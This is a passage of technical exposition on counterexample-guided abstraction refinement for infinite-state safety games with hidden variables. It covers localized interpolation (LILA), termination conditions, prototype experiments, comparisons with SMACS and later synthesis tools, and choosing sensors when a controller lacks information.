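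The algorithm starts at the root of the abstract tree with the exact set of possible locations. For each child node, it computes where the target could have moved and keeps the locations that fit the child's abstract state. The counterexample is real if the exact set at every leaf is over the limit. Otherwise it is spurious, and the path to a leaf within the limit guides the refinement.

In one example, the target moves on a grid with five columns, and the robot must always be able to narrow the target's position down to at most five locations. The initial abstraction has two blocks, one for the first two columns and one for the other three. A leaf of the abstract tree contains both blocks, which is far over the limit, but the exact set of possible locations there has only four, so the counterexample is spurious. After six rounds of refinement, the robot wins with 11 blocks instead of the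 22 locations the target can reach.

With a limit of two, the robot loses, and the algorithm proves this after one refinement, with only four blocks. A coarse abstraction can therefore be enough to prove a real loss, as long as the check itself uses exact sets.

The tree formula would not work for this game because it checks for one bad state at the end of each trace, whereas here the error is a property of the whole knowledge set. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that the refinement method for ordinary safety games gives the controller just enough information to stay safe, which does not bound the size of its knowledge sets.

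Their method depends on every node of the surveillance game's tree fixing what the robot observes. Each node either gives the target's exact location or records that the target is out of sight. This does not hold for the robot with the sensor yo, because the root of its abstract tree allows both yo = 0 and yo = 1. An algorithm that follows exact sets would have to try each reading separately, which is impossible if there are infinitely many. With the tree formula, the solver searches for a suitable reading.

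### Would seeing everything have helped?

A real loss can result from missing information or from a game that the player would lose even with full observation. The robot without the sensor loses because it cannot see y, and it would win with full observation. If it had to be through the door after three moves instead of four, it would have no time for the move north from y = 0 and would lose even if it saw everything. The tree formula is satisfiable in both games, so it does not distinguish the two causes.

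Changing how the hidden variables are indexed partly separates the two cases. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner remark that plays for different traces may differ before the actions do only because information is incomplete. Under full observation, a counterexample has a single state at each node, so two plays must be identical until the controller's actions differ. We express this by indexing the hidden variables in the same way as the observable ones, replacing v[n, τ] with v[n, p], and call the result the fully shared formula.

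If the fully shared formula is satisfiable, the controller loses even with full observation. A satisfying assignment gives one complete state to each sequence of actions that begins a trace. These states form a tree with one initial state at the root, a branch for every legal action, one environment reply to each action, and an error at the end of every path. This tree is a winning strategy for the environment against a controller that sees everything.

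In the game with three moves, the tree has 43 traces, and all of them lead to an error from y = 0. Setting the shared y₀ to 0 therefore satisfies the formula, so no sensor can help. In the game with four moves, the formula is unsatisfiable because the shared y₀ would have to be 0 for the plan EEE and 1 for the plan NEEE.

An unsatisfiable formula does not prove that better sensors would help. For example, in one game the environment first picks a visible number v, either 1 or 2, and a hidden bit h. The controller then answers 0 or 1. If v = 1, the answer must equal h. If v = 2, both answers are errors.

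The environment wins the abstract game with either value of v, and the solver may return a tree in which v = 1. In this tree, the answer 0 fails if h = 1, and the answer 1 fails if h = 0. The two traces have separate copies of h, so the ordinary tree formula is satisfiable and the loss is real. The fully shared formula is unsatisfiable because h cannot have both values. But a controller that sees h still loses, since the environment can pick v = 2.

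The tree records only one reply by the environment at each point, chosen to beat a poorly informed controller. The environment may need to play differently against a better-informed one. An unsatisfiable formula therefore shows only that this tree relies on the controller's lack of information. An algorithm has to solve the full-observation game to find out whether another tree works.

Fu and colleagues run the whole refinement procedure again, with the same rules but with every input variable observable. If the controller wins this second game, as the robot without the sensor does, limited sensing caused the first loss, and the designer can look for better sensors. If it loses again, the task is impossible however good the sensors are.

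The second run can take as much computation as the first, and on an infinite game it may never finish. Checking the fully shared formula takes only one more call to the solver, so it makes sense to do that first. If the formula is satisfiable, the second run is unnecessary.

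## Computing new predicates from a spurious counterexample

The trace formulas show whether a spurious counterexample comes from coarse moves or coarse observations, and the algorithm uses the same formulas to compute predicates that remove it. It can find predicates for the moves with a standard technique from program verification. Predicates for the observations are harder to find because each one must describe only what the controller sees at a single moment. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner developed a new algorithm to find them.

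### Working backwards from an impossible error

If a trace formula is unsatisfiable, transition refinement works backwards along the trace, from the leaves of the tree to its root. For each node n, it computes the set B(n) of concrete states that fit the node and from which the rest of the trace can still end in an error:

- At a leaf, B(n) contains the error states.
- At a node where the controller plays action a, B(n) contains the states from which a leads into B(m) for some child m, and the states where a is illegal.
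- At a node where the environment moves to a child m, B(n) contains the states from which it has a move into B(m).

The algorithm adds every predicate that occurs in the formulas describing these sets. It also adds predicates that name the actions in the trace, so that the abstract controller can choose each action separately.

In the coarse robot game, one move north can lead to the abstract errors only if y ≥ 3 or k > 2 before the move. The real robot starts with y ≤ 1 and k = 0. After the algorithm adds the predicates y ≥ 3 and k > 2, the start belongs to a group with y < 3 and k ≤ 2, from which one move north is safe.

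The new predicates also remove the error in general. They ensure that every group of states at a node n lies either entirely inside B(n) or entirely outside it. Because the trace formula is unsatisfiable, no initial state lies in the set at the root, so abstract play starts outside it. A group outside B(n) contains no state with a move into the next node's set, so play stays outside all the way to the leaf, where only the states inside the set are errors.

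Repeated refinement adds predicates further and further back from the error. Dimitrova starts the robot game with 11 predicates, and the abstraction has 26 by the time the missing information matters. The new ones include k > 2, k > 1 and k > 0, as well as x < 4, x < 2 and x < 0. Each series starts from a predicate in the error condition and moves back one step at a time. If moves are imprecise, the step size matches the worst case. In Fu and colleagues' case study, a move south covers between 1 and 1.5 units, and the final predicates include y ≤ −4, y ≤ −2.5 and y ≤ −1, which are 1.5 units apart.

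The backward pass collects every predicate it encounters, including hidden ones, which can greatly enlarge the abstract game. Dimitrova mentions interpolation as an alternative that can produce fewer predicates. For the plan of going north twice, interpolation gives only y ≥ 3 and k > 2.

### Separating traces with an interpolant

Observation refinement, which deals with trace formulas that contradict each other only when taken together, always uses interpolation. Given two formulas φ and ψ that contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula θ with three properties:

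- φ implies θ.
- θ contradicts ψ.
- θ contains only variables that occur in both φ and ψ.

In an example from Fu and colleagues, φ is the formula p = q + 1 ∧ p ≥ 4 and ψ is q ≤ 1. Then q ≥ 3 is an interpolant because it follows from φ, contradicts ψ and does not contain p, which does not occur in ψ. Another interpolant is q ≥ 2. Interpolants are not unique in general, as *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2009) points out.

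The formulas for two different traces share only observable variables, so an interpolant between them contains only those variables. For the robot with the sensor yo, the predicate yo ≤ 0 separates the first readings for which one plan fails from those for which the other fails. Dimitrova's procedure finds this predicate, which is the only one about yo that the controller needs.

A counterexample can have many traces, and the contradiction may involve more than two of them. The full procedure therefore works as follows.

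1. Find a minimal contradictory set of trace formulas, meaning that the set becomes satisfiable if any one formula is removed. Add predicates that name the actions of these traces.
2. Pick one formula φ from the set, and let ψ be the conjunction of the others.
3. Compute an interpolant θ for φ and ψ, and add its predicates.
4. Discard φ and add θ to each remaining formula as an extra condition. If at least two formulas remain, return to step 2.

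The following example shows why one interpolant may not be enough. The controller sees a number r, which is 1, 2 or 3, and must name it. Each choice fails if r is one of the other two numbers, which gives one formula per choice. Any two of these formulas can hold for the same r, but all three cannot, so the minimal contradictory set contains all three.

With the first formula as φ, r ≥ 2 is an interpolant because the other two hold together only if r = 1. Using this predicate, the controller can tell when to name 1, but not how to choose between 2 and 3. After step 4, the formula for naming 2 requires r = 3 and the formula for naming 3 requires r = 2. The next interpolant, r ≥ 3, separates these, and the controller can now identify every value.

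### Why each predicate must concern a single moment

A predicate groups game states, so it can refer only to variable values in a single state. But two traces may share readings from several moments, and an interpolant between them can combine these readings in one inequality.

The sorting machine from the previous section illustrates the problem. Write s for the size reading and w for the rough weight read one step later. Items of type 0 always give w < 3 at size 1 and w < 6 at size 2, and items of type 1 never do. The single inequality

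w < 3s

separates the two types perfectly and uses only observable variables, so it is a valid interpolant. But it compares a weight with a size read one step earlier. By the time the arm reads the weight, the size variable has been reset to 0, so in that state the predicate "weight < 3 × size" would just mean that the weight is negative.

Interpolation in program verification avoids this problem by cutting a single run in two. Rümmer (2026) explains in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* that the formulas for the steps before and after the cut share only the values of the program's variables at the cut. Every predicate in the interpolant therefore concerns that one moment, but it may contain any program variable, including ones that a controller could not see.

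| What the interpolant separates | Only observable variables? | Only one moment per predicate? |
|---|---|---|
| The two halves of one run | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Two traces of a counterexample tree | Yes | Not guaranteed |

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner need both properties. They separate whole traces, which makes the predicates observable, and also require the interpolant to be localized, meaning that each inequality contains variables from only one moment. The full formula may still refer to several moments, as "s ≥ 2 and w < 6" does. Fu and colleagues' shorter description of the method requires only an ordinary interpolant, so it does not rule out predicates like w < 3s.

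### The LILA algorithm

LILA (Linear Interpolation with Localized Atoms) computes localized interpolants for linear inequalities. It is based on Farkas' lemma from linear programming. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up cancels all the variables and leaves a false statement such as 0 ≤ −1.

If the inequalities come from two formulas φ and ψ, the part of the sum that comes from φ is an ordinary interpolant. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes it geometrically as a flat boundary between two polyhedra, the solution sets of φ and ψ. LILA needs boundaries that each involve variables from only one moment, so it splits φ's part of the sum into one piece per moment.

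In the following example, the controller reads u at the first moment and v at the second, and h is a hidden variable at the first moment.

- φ: u ≥ h + 1, h ≥ 1 and v ≥ 3
- ψ: u + v ≤ 4

Adding the three inequalities of φ gives u + v ≥ 5, which contradicts ψ. This sum is an ordinary interpolant, but it mixes the two moments. LILA looks for separate multipliers for each moment.

| Inequality in φ | Multiplier for the first moment | Multiplier for the second moment |
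|---|---|---|
| u ≥ h + 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h ≥ 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v ≥ 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Resulting inequality | u ≥ 2 | v ≥ 3 |

The result, "u ≥ 2 and v ≥ 3", is a localized interpolant. The hidden variable h has cancelled out, and the two inequalities still add up to u + v ≥ 5, which contradicts ψ.

In general, write the inequalities of φ as Ax ≤ a and those of ψ as Bx ≤ b, where x lists all the variables. Let X₀, …, Xₙ be the sets of variables that belong to moments 0 to n. LILA searches for non-negative row vectors λ₀, …, λₙ and μ that meet three conditions:

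(λ₀ + … + λₙ)A + μB = 0,

(λ₀ + … + λₙ)a + μb < 0,

λⱼA has coefficient 0 for every variable outside Xⱼ.

The first two conditions make the weighted sum a contradiction, and the third keeps each piece within its own moment. The interpolant is the conjunction of the inequalities λⱼAx ≤ λⱼa. The multipliers are the only unknowns and appear linearly, so a linear programming solver can find them. LILA treats strict inequalities as separate cases, because a sum that comes to 0 < 0 is also a contradiction.

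Any formula that LILA returns is a localized interpolant. Each piece follows from φ because it is a non-negative combination of φ's inequalities, and the pieces add up to an inequality that contradicts ψ. A variable that occurs only in φ cannot cancel against ψ's inequalities. It belongs to only one moment, so it must cancel within that moment's piece.

Dimitrova also proves a relative form of completeness. If there is a localized interpolant that consists of one inequality per moment, joined by "and", LILA finds one. Suitable multipliers exist because any linear inequality implied by φ can be obtained, possibly in a stronger form, as a non-negative combination of φ's inequalities. Allowing several inequalities per moment would not help, because one could add those for the same moment together, using their weights from the contradiction with ψ.

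### When LILA finds no interpolant

Some localized interpolants need "or" instead of "and". One of Rümmer's examples for ordinary interpolation becomes such a case if x is a reading at one moment, z is a reading at the next, and y is hidden:

- φ: y ≥ 1 and z ≥ x + 2y + 2
- ψ: x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2

Rümmer doubles the first inequality of φ and adds the second, which gives the interpolant z − x ≥ 4. This interpolant cannot be split by moment because the only inequality in φ that contains x also contains z. LILA therefore reports failure.

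The algorithm then swaps the two formulas and tries again. Each inequality in ψ concerns a single moment, so LILA returns "x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2" as an interpolant for ψ and φ. Its negation, "x < 0 or z > 2", is an interpolant for φ and ψ, and each of its inequalities also concerns a single moment.

If both attempts fail, a localized interpolant may still exist in a more complicated form. Suppose the controller reads a number u and then a number v, both between 0 and 3. Let φ be v ≤ u and ψ be v ≥ u + 1. On a plane with axes u and v, their solutions form two triangles separated by a diagonal strip. No single rectangle contains one triangle and avoids the other, but several rectangles arranged in a staircase do. Splitting φ into cases at u = 1 and u = 2 lets LILA find an interpolant for each case. When u < 1, for instance, φ implies v < 1, which contradicts ψ.

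Dimitrova's fallback automates this search. It allows only predicates that compare one variable with an integer between −m and m. If LILA fails, the fallback divides φ or ψ into cases by comparing a variable with one of these integers, and tries each case. When it can't divide them further, it increases m. If there is an interpolant that only compares single variables with integers, the fallback finds one. According to *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, earlier work on program verification had used a restricted language of this kind to keep refinement from running forever.

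Sometimes no localized interpolant exists. Suppose u and v can be any whole numbers, and the controller must say whether v ≤ u or v ≥ u + 1. The real controller can remember u and compare it with v. But any finite list of predicates about u has the same truth values for two different values of u, say 5 and 8. If v = 8, the correct answer is "v ≥ u + 1" when u = 5 and "v ≤ u" when u = 8, so the predicates are not enough to determine it. The fallback would keep increasing m forever. Keeping a visible copy of u in the game until the second moment solves the problem, because "v is at most the copy of u" is a predicate about a single state.

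### The predicates for the sorting machine

So far φ and ψ have been lists of inequalities joined by "and", but trace formulas usually contain "or" as well. The algorithm rewrites each formula as a list of alternative cases and computes an interpolant for every pair of cases. For each case of φ, it uses "and" to join the interpolants for all cases of ψ. It then uses "or" to join the results. Rümmer gives the same rules for ordinary interpolants.

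For the sorting machine, let φ be the formula for wrongly choosing box 1 and ψ the formula for wrongly choosing box 0. If we leave out the hidden variables, each formula allows three combinations of readings. The table's rows are the cases of φ, its columns are the cases of ψ, and each cell contains an interpolant for the pair.

| | s = 1, 3 ≤ w < 6 | s = 1, w ≥ 6 | s = 2, w ≥ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
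| s = 1, w < 3 | w < 3 | w < 3 | w < 3 |
| s = 2, w < 3 | w < 3 | w < 3 | w < 3 |
| s = 2, 3 ≤ w < 6 | s ≥ 2 | s ≥ 2 | w < 6 |

The first two rows give w < 3, and the third gives "s ≥ 2 and w < 6". The complete interpolant is therefore

w < 3, or (s ≥ 2 and w < 6).

Every type 0 item satisfies this formula and no type 1 item does. The formula separates the same readings as w < 3s, but each of its inequalities concerns only one moment. Its predicates are size ≥ 2, which applies when the arm reads the size, and weight < 3 and weight < 6, which apply when the arm reads the weight. Dimitrova's procedure finds the same three predicates.

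The number of pairs is the product of the numbers of cases, so this method becomes slow when formulas contain many alternatives. Dimitrova's implementation avoids listing all the pairs. It takes the contradictory sets of inequalities from a logic solver's proof, applies LILA to each, and combines the results.

### Why the moves may need refining again

The three new predicates are not yet enough for the abstract controller to win. The controller can now observe which range each reading falls in, but the abstract game has no predicate about the item's type or true weight, so nothing connects the readings to the type. The abstract environment can therefore show a size of 2 and a weight below 3 and still count either box as wrong.

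The size has two possible ranges and the weight has three, so the environment has six versions of the old counterexample, one for each combination. In each version, at least one of the two trace formulas is now unsatisfiable. For example, if the size is 2 and the weight reading is below 3, box 0 would be wrong only for a type 1 item. But a type 1 item of size 2 weighs more than 7, so its weight reading cannot be below 3.

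This is a fault in the abstract moves, so the algorithm returns to transition refinement. Working backwards from the error, it finds that choosing box 0 can fail only if the type is 1. Before the weight reading, failure also requires the true weight to be below 3. The backward passes through the six trees give hidden predicates for the item's type and for whether its true weight is below 3 or below 6. With these predicates, the size reading rules out some combinations of type and true weight, and the weight reading then identifies the type.

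| Size reading | Combinations still possible | Box if w < 3 | Box if 3 ≤ w < 6 | Box if w ≥ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type 0 below 3; type 1 from 3 to 6; type 1 at least 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Type 0 below 3; type 0 from 3 to 6; type 1 at least 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The hidden predicates also serve as the abstract controller's memory. The size variable is back at 0 when the arm reads the weight, so the predicate size ≥ 2 is then false whatever the item's size was. The abstract state carries the first reading forward only as the set of combinations in the second column.

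After every observation refinement, Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's algorithm searches the refined game for counterexample trees that follow the old tree and applies transition refinement to each one. Dimitrova proves that every such tree has at least one unsatisfiable trace formula, so transition refinement always applies.

Suppose, for contradiction, that all the trace formulas of a surviving tree are satisfiable, and take one concrete play for each trace. Because the surviving tree follows the old one, these plays also satisfy the old trace formulas. The interpolants then guarantee that two of the plays differ on one of the new observable predicates before their actions differ. This is a contradiction, because both plays pass through the same abstract states until their actions differ, and all the concrete states in an abstract state agree on every observable predicate.

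## The complete loop: guarantees and measured performance

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner combine abstraction, the counterexample check and both kinds of refinement in one loop. In Dimitrova's dissertation, it runs as follows.

1. Start with the predicates in the error condition and a predicate for whose turn it is.
2. Build the abstract game and solve it.
3. If the controller wins, return its strategy and stop.
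4. Otherwise, take a counterexample tree and test its tree formula. If the formula is satisfiable, return the tree and stop.
5. If some trace formula is unsatisfiable on its own, use it to compute predicates that make the abstract moves more exact.
6. If every trace formula is satisfiable on its own, compute observable predicates by interpolation. Then find the trees in the refined game that follow the old one, and apply step 5 to each of them.
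7. Add the new predicates and return to step 2.

Step 3 returns a finite-state controller for the concrete game. The controller may use more memory than necessary, even if a memoryless one exists. Step 4 returns a real counterexample, which shows that every observation-based strategy loses.

Whichever answer the loop returns is correct, because an abstract win always carries over to the concrete game and the tree formula is exact. Neither fact depends on how the algorithm chooses its predicates, so a poor choice can slow the loop down or keep it running forever, but it can't produce a wrong answer.

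### Progress without termination

When a spurious counterexample tree prompts a refinement, the refined abstract game contains no counterexample tree that follows that tree. One tree follows another if each of its paths matches a path of the same length in the other tree, and each abstract state and action on the path covers no more than its counterpart.

This progress property does not imply that the loop stops, because the environment may win the next game with a different tree. This happens in the lamp game described earlier. The controller can win that game, so step 4 can never return a real counterexample. But winning requires unlimited memory, so step 3 can never return a strategy either. Once the abstract controller can count up to ten flashes, for example, the environment can still win by using eleven.

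### When the loop must stop

Dimitrova proves that the loop terminates if the game has a suitable finite collection of regions, which are sets of states that predicates can describe. The main conditions are:

- Unions, intersections and differences of regions are regions.
- The initial states form a region, and so do the error states.
- For each region, the states from which a given action can lead into it form a region, and so do the states from which the environment can move into it. The predicates that describe these sets must belong to the collection too.
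- Some of the regions are observable. If two plays both end in an error (or a state with no legal move) and look different at some moment, an observable region must separate them at that moment or earlier.

The interpolation procedure must also return only interpolants made of observable regions, and must find one whenever one exists. Every predicate the loop adds then comes from the finite collection. By the progress property, a loop that ran forever would split abstract states infinitely often, which is impossible with finitely many regions.

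The condition on observable regions fails in the earlier game of comparing two whole numbers read one after the other. No finite list of predicates is enough for that game.

The loop requires only that a finite division of the states exists, and it computes as much of that division as it needs. The antichain method of De Wulf and colleagues also requires a finite division, but the user has to supply it.

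Dimitrova makes this result more concrete for games described in linear arithmetic, based on the fallback interpolation procedure from the previous section. That procedure produces only bounded rectangular predicates, which compare single variables with integers between −m and m. If the game has a suitable collection whose observable regions are such predicates, the loop terminates, and the user doesn't have to know m in advance. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner note that timed games and games on bounded rectangular automata qualify if their observations meet the condition above.

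These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the original robot game, one move east takes the robot from x < 4 into x < 6, from x < 2 into x < 4, and so on without end, so no finite set of these predicates is closed under the robot's moves. The sensor yo can also show infinitely many values. The loop still solves the game because it needs only a few of these predicates before the controller wins.

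### Four experiments

The 2008 paper contains no experiments. For her dissertation, Dimitrova wrote a prototype in C++ that uses existing solvers for logical formulas and linear programs, and tested it on two protocols and two robot problems. She translated the protocols into games by hand.

In the Bakery game, which extends the earlier bakery example, process B still lacks its waiting condition and must now also choose its ticket, which can be 0, A's ticket or one more than A's ticket. The two processes must never be in their critical sections at the same time. B must also allow itself to enter after a limited number of steps by A, since otherwise it could stay safe by waiting forever. This limit turns the progress requirement into a safety condition.

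B can read A's ticket only on B's turn to run, so the game contains both the hidden current ticket and a visible copy. The final abstraction compares B's ticket with the copy and records whether each is above 0. With these predicates, B can follow the protocol's rule of entering when A's ticket is 0 or at least as large as its own.

Fischer's protocol relies on timing instead of tickets. A process that finds a shared lock free must write its number to the lock within a set time. It then waits and enters its critical section only if the lock still holds its number. Process A takes at most one time unit to write and waits at least two. The controller must choose one or two units for each of process B's limits, and the prototype finds that B needs the same limits as A. If B waited only one unit, A could overwrite the lock just after B had checked it, and both processes could be in their critical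 sections at once.

The Robot game is the one with the sensor yo. In the Sensors game, the robot starts at x = 4 and y = 3, so it needs only one move east to get through the door. Its moves north and south are imprecise, each covering between 1 and 1.5 units. The sensor gives the exact value of y after every other one of these moves, starting with the first, and an interval of possible values after the rest.

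One move south takes this robot to some y between 1.5 and 2. At y = 2 the door is closed, so it must go south again. At y = 1.5 it must go east at once, because another move south could take it to y = 0, where the door is also closed. In between, either choice works. The prototype finds two predicates that compare the lower end of the sensor's interval with 3/2, and these are enough to choose correctly. (The bounded rectangular version allows only whole numbers, but a comparison with 2 would work too.)

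| Game | Iterations | Predicates | Most abstract states explored | Time | Observation refinement | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 5 | 25 | 897 | 10.98 s | Not needed | Not needed |
| Fischer | 6 | 27 | 5,559 | 18.58 s | Not needed | Not needed |
| Robot | 16 | 30 | 1,158 | 31.48 s | Needed | Needed |
| Sensors | 14 | 34 | 1,088 | 38.43 s | Needed | Needed |

The number of abstract states is the maximum over all iterations. In the two protocols, transition refinement happened to produce enough observable predicates for the controller to win. In the robot games it did not, so the prototype computed the missing ones by interpolation.

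The Robot game also shows that the choice of observable variables affects the number of predicates. With the separate sensor variable, the prototype generates only one predicate about yo. Dimitrova notes that if y itself is observable, the predicates that transition refinement generates about y become observable too, although the controller doesn't need most of them.

Running time depended more on the number of iterations than on the size of the abstract games. The average time per iteration ranged from 2.0 to 3.1 seconds. The prototype explored about five times as many abstract states for Fischer as for Sensors but took half as long. Dimitrova explains that analysing counterexamples and computing predicates can take much of the time, and that the prototype builds only the parts of the abstract game it needs and reuses results from earlier iterations. The relationship is only approximate,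 since Sensors took longer than Robot despite needing two fewer iterations.

The experiments show that the method can solve small infinite games with hidden variables, including two that need both observation refinement and memory. They provide little evidence of how it scales, because Dimitrova did not vary the size of any game. The number of traces in a counterexample tree can grow exponentially with its depth. The controller wins all four games, so the experiments also don't measure how long the method takes to prove a real loss.

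The prototype ran on one core of an Intel Core 2 Duo with 3.4 GB of memory. A modern computer would be faster but would not change the number of iterations or prevent the trees from growing.

### Later implementations

In 2014, Fu and colleagues applied the method to the robot with two moving obstacles described earlier. In 2017, Bharadwaj and colleagues cited that work and the original 2008 paper as uses of counterexample-guided refinement with partial information, both limited to safety.

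The method for tracking a moving target also covers other objectives, but only in finite games. In the grid example, refinement reduces the number of possible knowledge sets from 2²² (about four million) to 2¹¹ (2,048). The method then passes the abstract game to an existing synthesis tool.

They also consider a robot whose uncertainty may grow, as long as the uncertainty keeps returning to within a fixed limit. A counterexample to this requirement is a graph with cycles instead of a finite tree, because the target has to keep the uncertainty above the limit forever. The algorithm follows the exact knowledge sets around the graph. If one of them falls within the limit on some cycle, the counterexample is spurious.

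### SMACS

Dimitrova identifies SMACS as the only other tool of the time that handled both infinite state spaces and partial observation. Kalyon, Le Gall and colleagues describe it in *Symbolic Supervisory Control of Infinite Transition Systems under Partial Observation* (2012). The controller observes the state through a mask, which can hide a variable or make its value imprecise, and keeps the system out of bad states by forbidding some of its actions.

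SMACS first works backwards to find the states from which the system can reach a bad state through uncontrollable actions alone. It then forbids a controllable action at an observation if the action could lead into this set from at least one state that produces the observation. On an infinite system the backward computation may never finish, so SMACS replaces the exact set with a larger one that is easier to compute. In one example, the exact analysis of a loop would take 1,000 steps, while the approximate analysis takes two.

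SMACS therefore always terminates, while Dimitrova's loop may not. But SMACS may forbid safe actions and may fail to find a controller even when one exists.

The tool produces only memoryless controllers, which can forbid actions unnecessarily. Kalyon and colleagues give an example in which a system starts in one of two locations, and the controller can observe which one only at the start. A counter then rises from 1 to 2, after which an action leads to a bad state from one location and to a harmless state from the other. A memoryless controller must always forbid this action, but a controller that remembers its last two observations can allow it in the harmless case. If the counter has to rise to k + 1 first, remembering the last k observations is not enough.

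The paper also defines an online controller that updates the set of possible states after every observation, so it handles this example for any k. This set is a knowledge set, computed during play instead of in advance. But Kalyon and colleagues implemented only the memoryless algorithms in SMACS.

Dimitrova argues that SMACS could not solve any of her four games, even the two protocols with memoryless solutions, because it only analyses the game backwards. For instance, B can safely enter its critical section when A's ticket is 0, because A is never in its own critical section with that ticket. Backward analysis alone does not rule out a state where A is in its critical section with ticket 0, so SMACS would not let B enter. Dimitrova does not report running SMACS on these games.

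### Recent tools for infinite games

*Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (2023) introduced attractor acceleration, one of several other methods researchers have since developed for solving infinite games. Suppose a player wants to reach y ≤ 0 and can lower y by 1 each round. The backward computation finds that the player wins from y ≤ 1, then from y ≤ 2, and so on forever. An acceleration lemma proves in one step that the player wins from every value of y. The technique also applies to safety games, where the environment tries to reach an error state.

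Heim and Dimitrova (2026) build complicated lemmas from simple ones in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*. They observe that abstraction methods are limited by how well their refinement step finds the relevant predicates. Abstraction can still support acceleration, as in *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024), which uses finite abstractions to find smaller games within the full one that are worth solving first.

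Synthesis modulo theories starts from a temporal logic formula whose atomic conditions, such as x < 2, concern numbers. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) groups the environment's inputs by the responses they leave open to the controller. The resulting Boolean problem has a solution exactly when the original one does, so the abstraction needs no refinement. However, each atomic condition can relate only values from the same moment.

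In parameterized synthesis, one program must work for every value of certain constants. In *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, Maderbacher and Bloem (2025) solve the problem for a few values, generalize the resulting programs and try to prove the general version correct. In one example, a robot moves between the two ends of a track of any length while wind pushes it. The program can read the positions of both ends and the current wind, so this is not a problem with hidden information.

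Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games*, look for a function whose value falls with every move until play reaches the target. They consider only memoryless strategies, which are always enough when the players see the whole state. The robot with the sensor yo shows that such strategies are not always enough with imperfect information.

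None of these four approaches provides for variables hidden from the controller.

| Approach | Variables in the model | What the controller can use |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor acceleration | Inputs and program variables | The full history of both |
| Synthesis modulo theories | Variables set by the environment and by the controller | Every value the environment sets |
| Parameterized synthesis | Parameters, inputs and state variables | All three |
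| Polynomial reachability games | Real-valued variables and a position in a finite graph | The full state |

Comparing such tools is difficult even for games with perfect information. *Issy* (2025), a tool paper, points out that infinite-state synthesis, unlike finite-state synthesis, has no established input format.

In some games, a user can remove the hidden variables by hand before using one of these tools. For the robot without the sensor, the possible values of y always run from some number l to l + 1. The user can replace y with a visible variable l, which starts at 0 and changes by 1 with each move north or south. Crossing the wall is safe only if every possible value of y lies within the door, which requires l > 0 and l + 1 < 2. No whole number l meets both conditions, so a tool for full observation would correctly find that the robot loses.

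This works only if a fixed number of variables can describe every knowledge set that may occur, and the user has to find that description. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's loop instead searches for suitable predicates automatically, though it may never find enough of them.

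## When the information is missing: choosing what to observe

If the controller loses because it cannot see enough, no refinement of the abstraction will make it win. The concrete game has to change, through its sensors, its plant (the system under control, including its motors) or its requirement. In the robot game, either the sensor yo or a finer motor would work. With the finer motor, half a step north takes the robot from y = 0 to 0.5 and from y = 1 to 1.5, both inside the door, and three moves east then complete the task without observing y. Relaxing the requirement helps less. A longer deadline changes nothing, because whole steps can never bring the robot inside the door from both of two neighbouring values of y. With no deadline, the robot can stay safely in the left half forever, which defeats the purpose.

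Observation refinement gives the abstract controller a predicate, such as yo ≤ 0, about a variable that the real controller can already read, so it takes computing time but, unlike adding a sensor, no new hardware. The abstract game may also include a predicate about a hidden variable, such as y ≤ 0, but the controller cannot read its value until someone installs a sensor for y.

### From a failed synthesis to a list of sensors

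Fu and colleagues use abstraction to decide which sensors to add. Their method takes as input the game, its error condition and a sensor model. The sensor model assigns each of the environment's variables a formula that is true in exactly the states where the controller can observe that variable. The formula is always true for a perfect sensor and always false for a missing one.

If the controller loses with its current sensors, the method runs the refinement loop again with every variable visible. If the controller then wins, the method returns the predicates of the final abstraction. The predicates about variables the current sensors can't observe show which sensors to add, and the constants in those predicates show how precise the sensors must be.

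The returned predicates are sufficient because the winning abstract strategy depends only on their truth values. A controller that learns these values at every turn can follow the strategy.

These predicates may be far more than the controller needs, however. For the robot without yo, the list would include k > 3, because the loop starts with the predicates in the error condition. Taken literally, the list would require a sensor for the move counter, although the robot can count its own moves. It would also include y ≥ 4 and y ≤ −4 and require their values throughout the game, although one reading of y at the start is enough for a controller with memory. The run with full observation cannot show this, because a controller that sees everything needs no memory.

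The case study is the earlier example with two moving obstacles, in which the robot must reach the right half of the room and stay there. Besides the version where the robot gets an exact reading of y only at every other step, Fu and colleagues try one where it also cannot see the obstacle in the opposite half of the room.

| | Exact y at every other step | Also one obstacle out of sight |
|---|---|---|
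| Iterations | 17 | 21 |
| Predicates | 45 | 60 |
| Abstract states | 2,516 | 8,855 |
| Time | 5.8 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Result | Robot wins | Robot wins |

The robot wins both times, so the procedure never reaches the run with full observation, and the case study doesn't test whether a failed synthesis leads to a good choice of new sensor. It does show how the method can identify information that the controller doesn't need. In the first version, the robot keeps a lower and an upper bound on y, but no predicate includes the upper bound or the vertical position of one of the obstacles. The winning strategy uses neither, so a designer could leave them out.

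### Learning from the time at which things happen

A controller with a clock can infer hidden facts from the timing of what it sees. *Counterexample-guided Synthesis of Observation Predicates* (Dimitrova and Finkbeiner, 2012) gives the example of a conveyor belt that carries two types of box, each of which needs its own piston to push it off. A sensor detects a box but not its type. Detection happens between 4 and 6 seconds after the start for a box of type 1, and between 7 and 8 seconds for a box of type 2. A box of either type is certain to be in front of its piston between 10 and 11 seconds.

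The controller has a clock y that starts with the belt. It can win with two predicates:

- If y ≥ 7 when the sensor detects the box, the box is of type 2. This is a decision predicate, which tells the controller what to do.
- When y = 10.5, the controller fires the piston. This is an action point, which tells it when to act.

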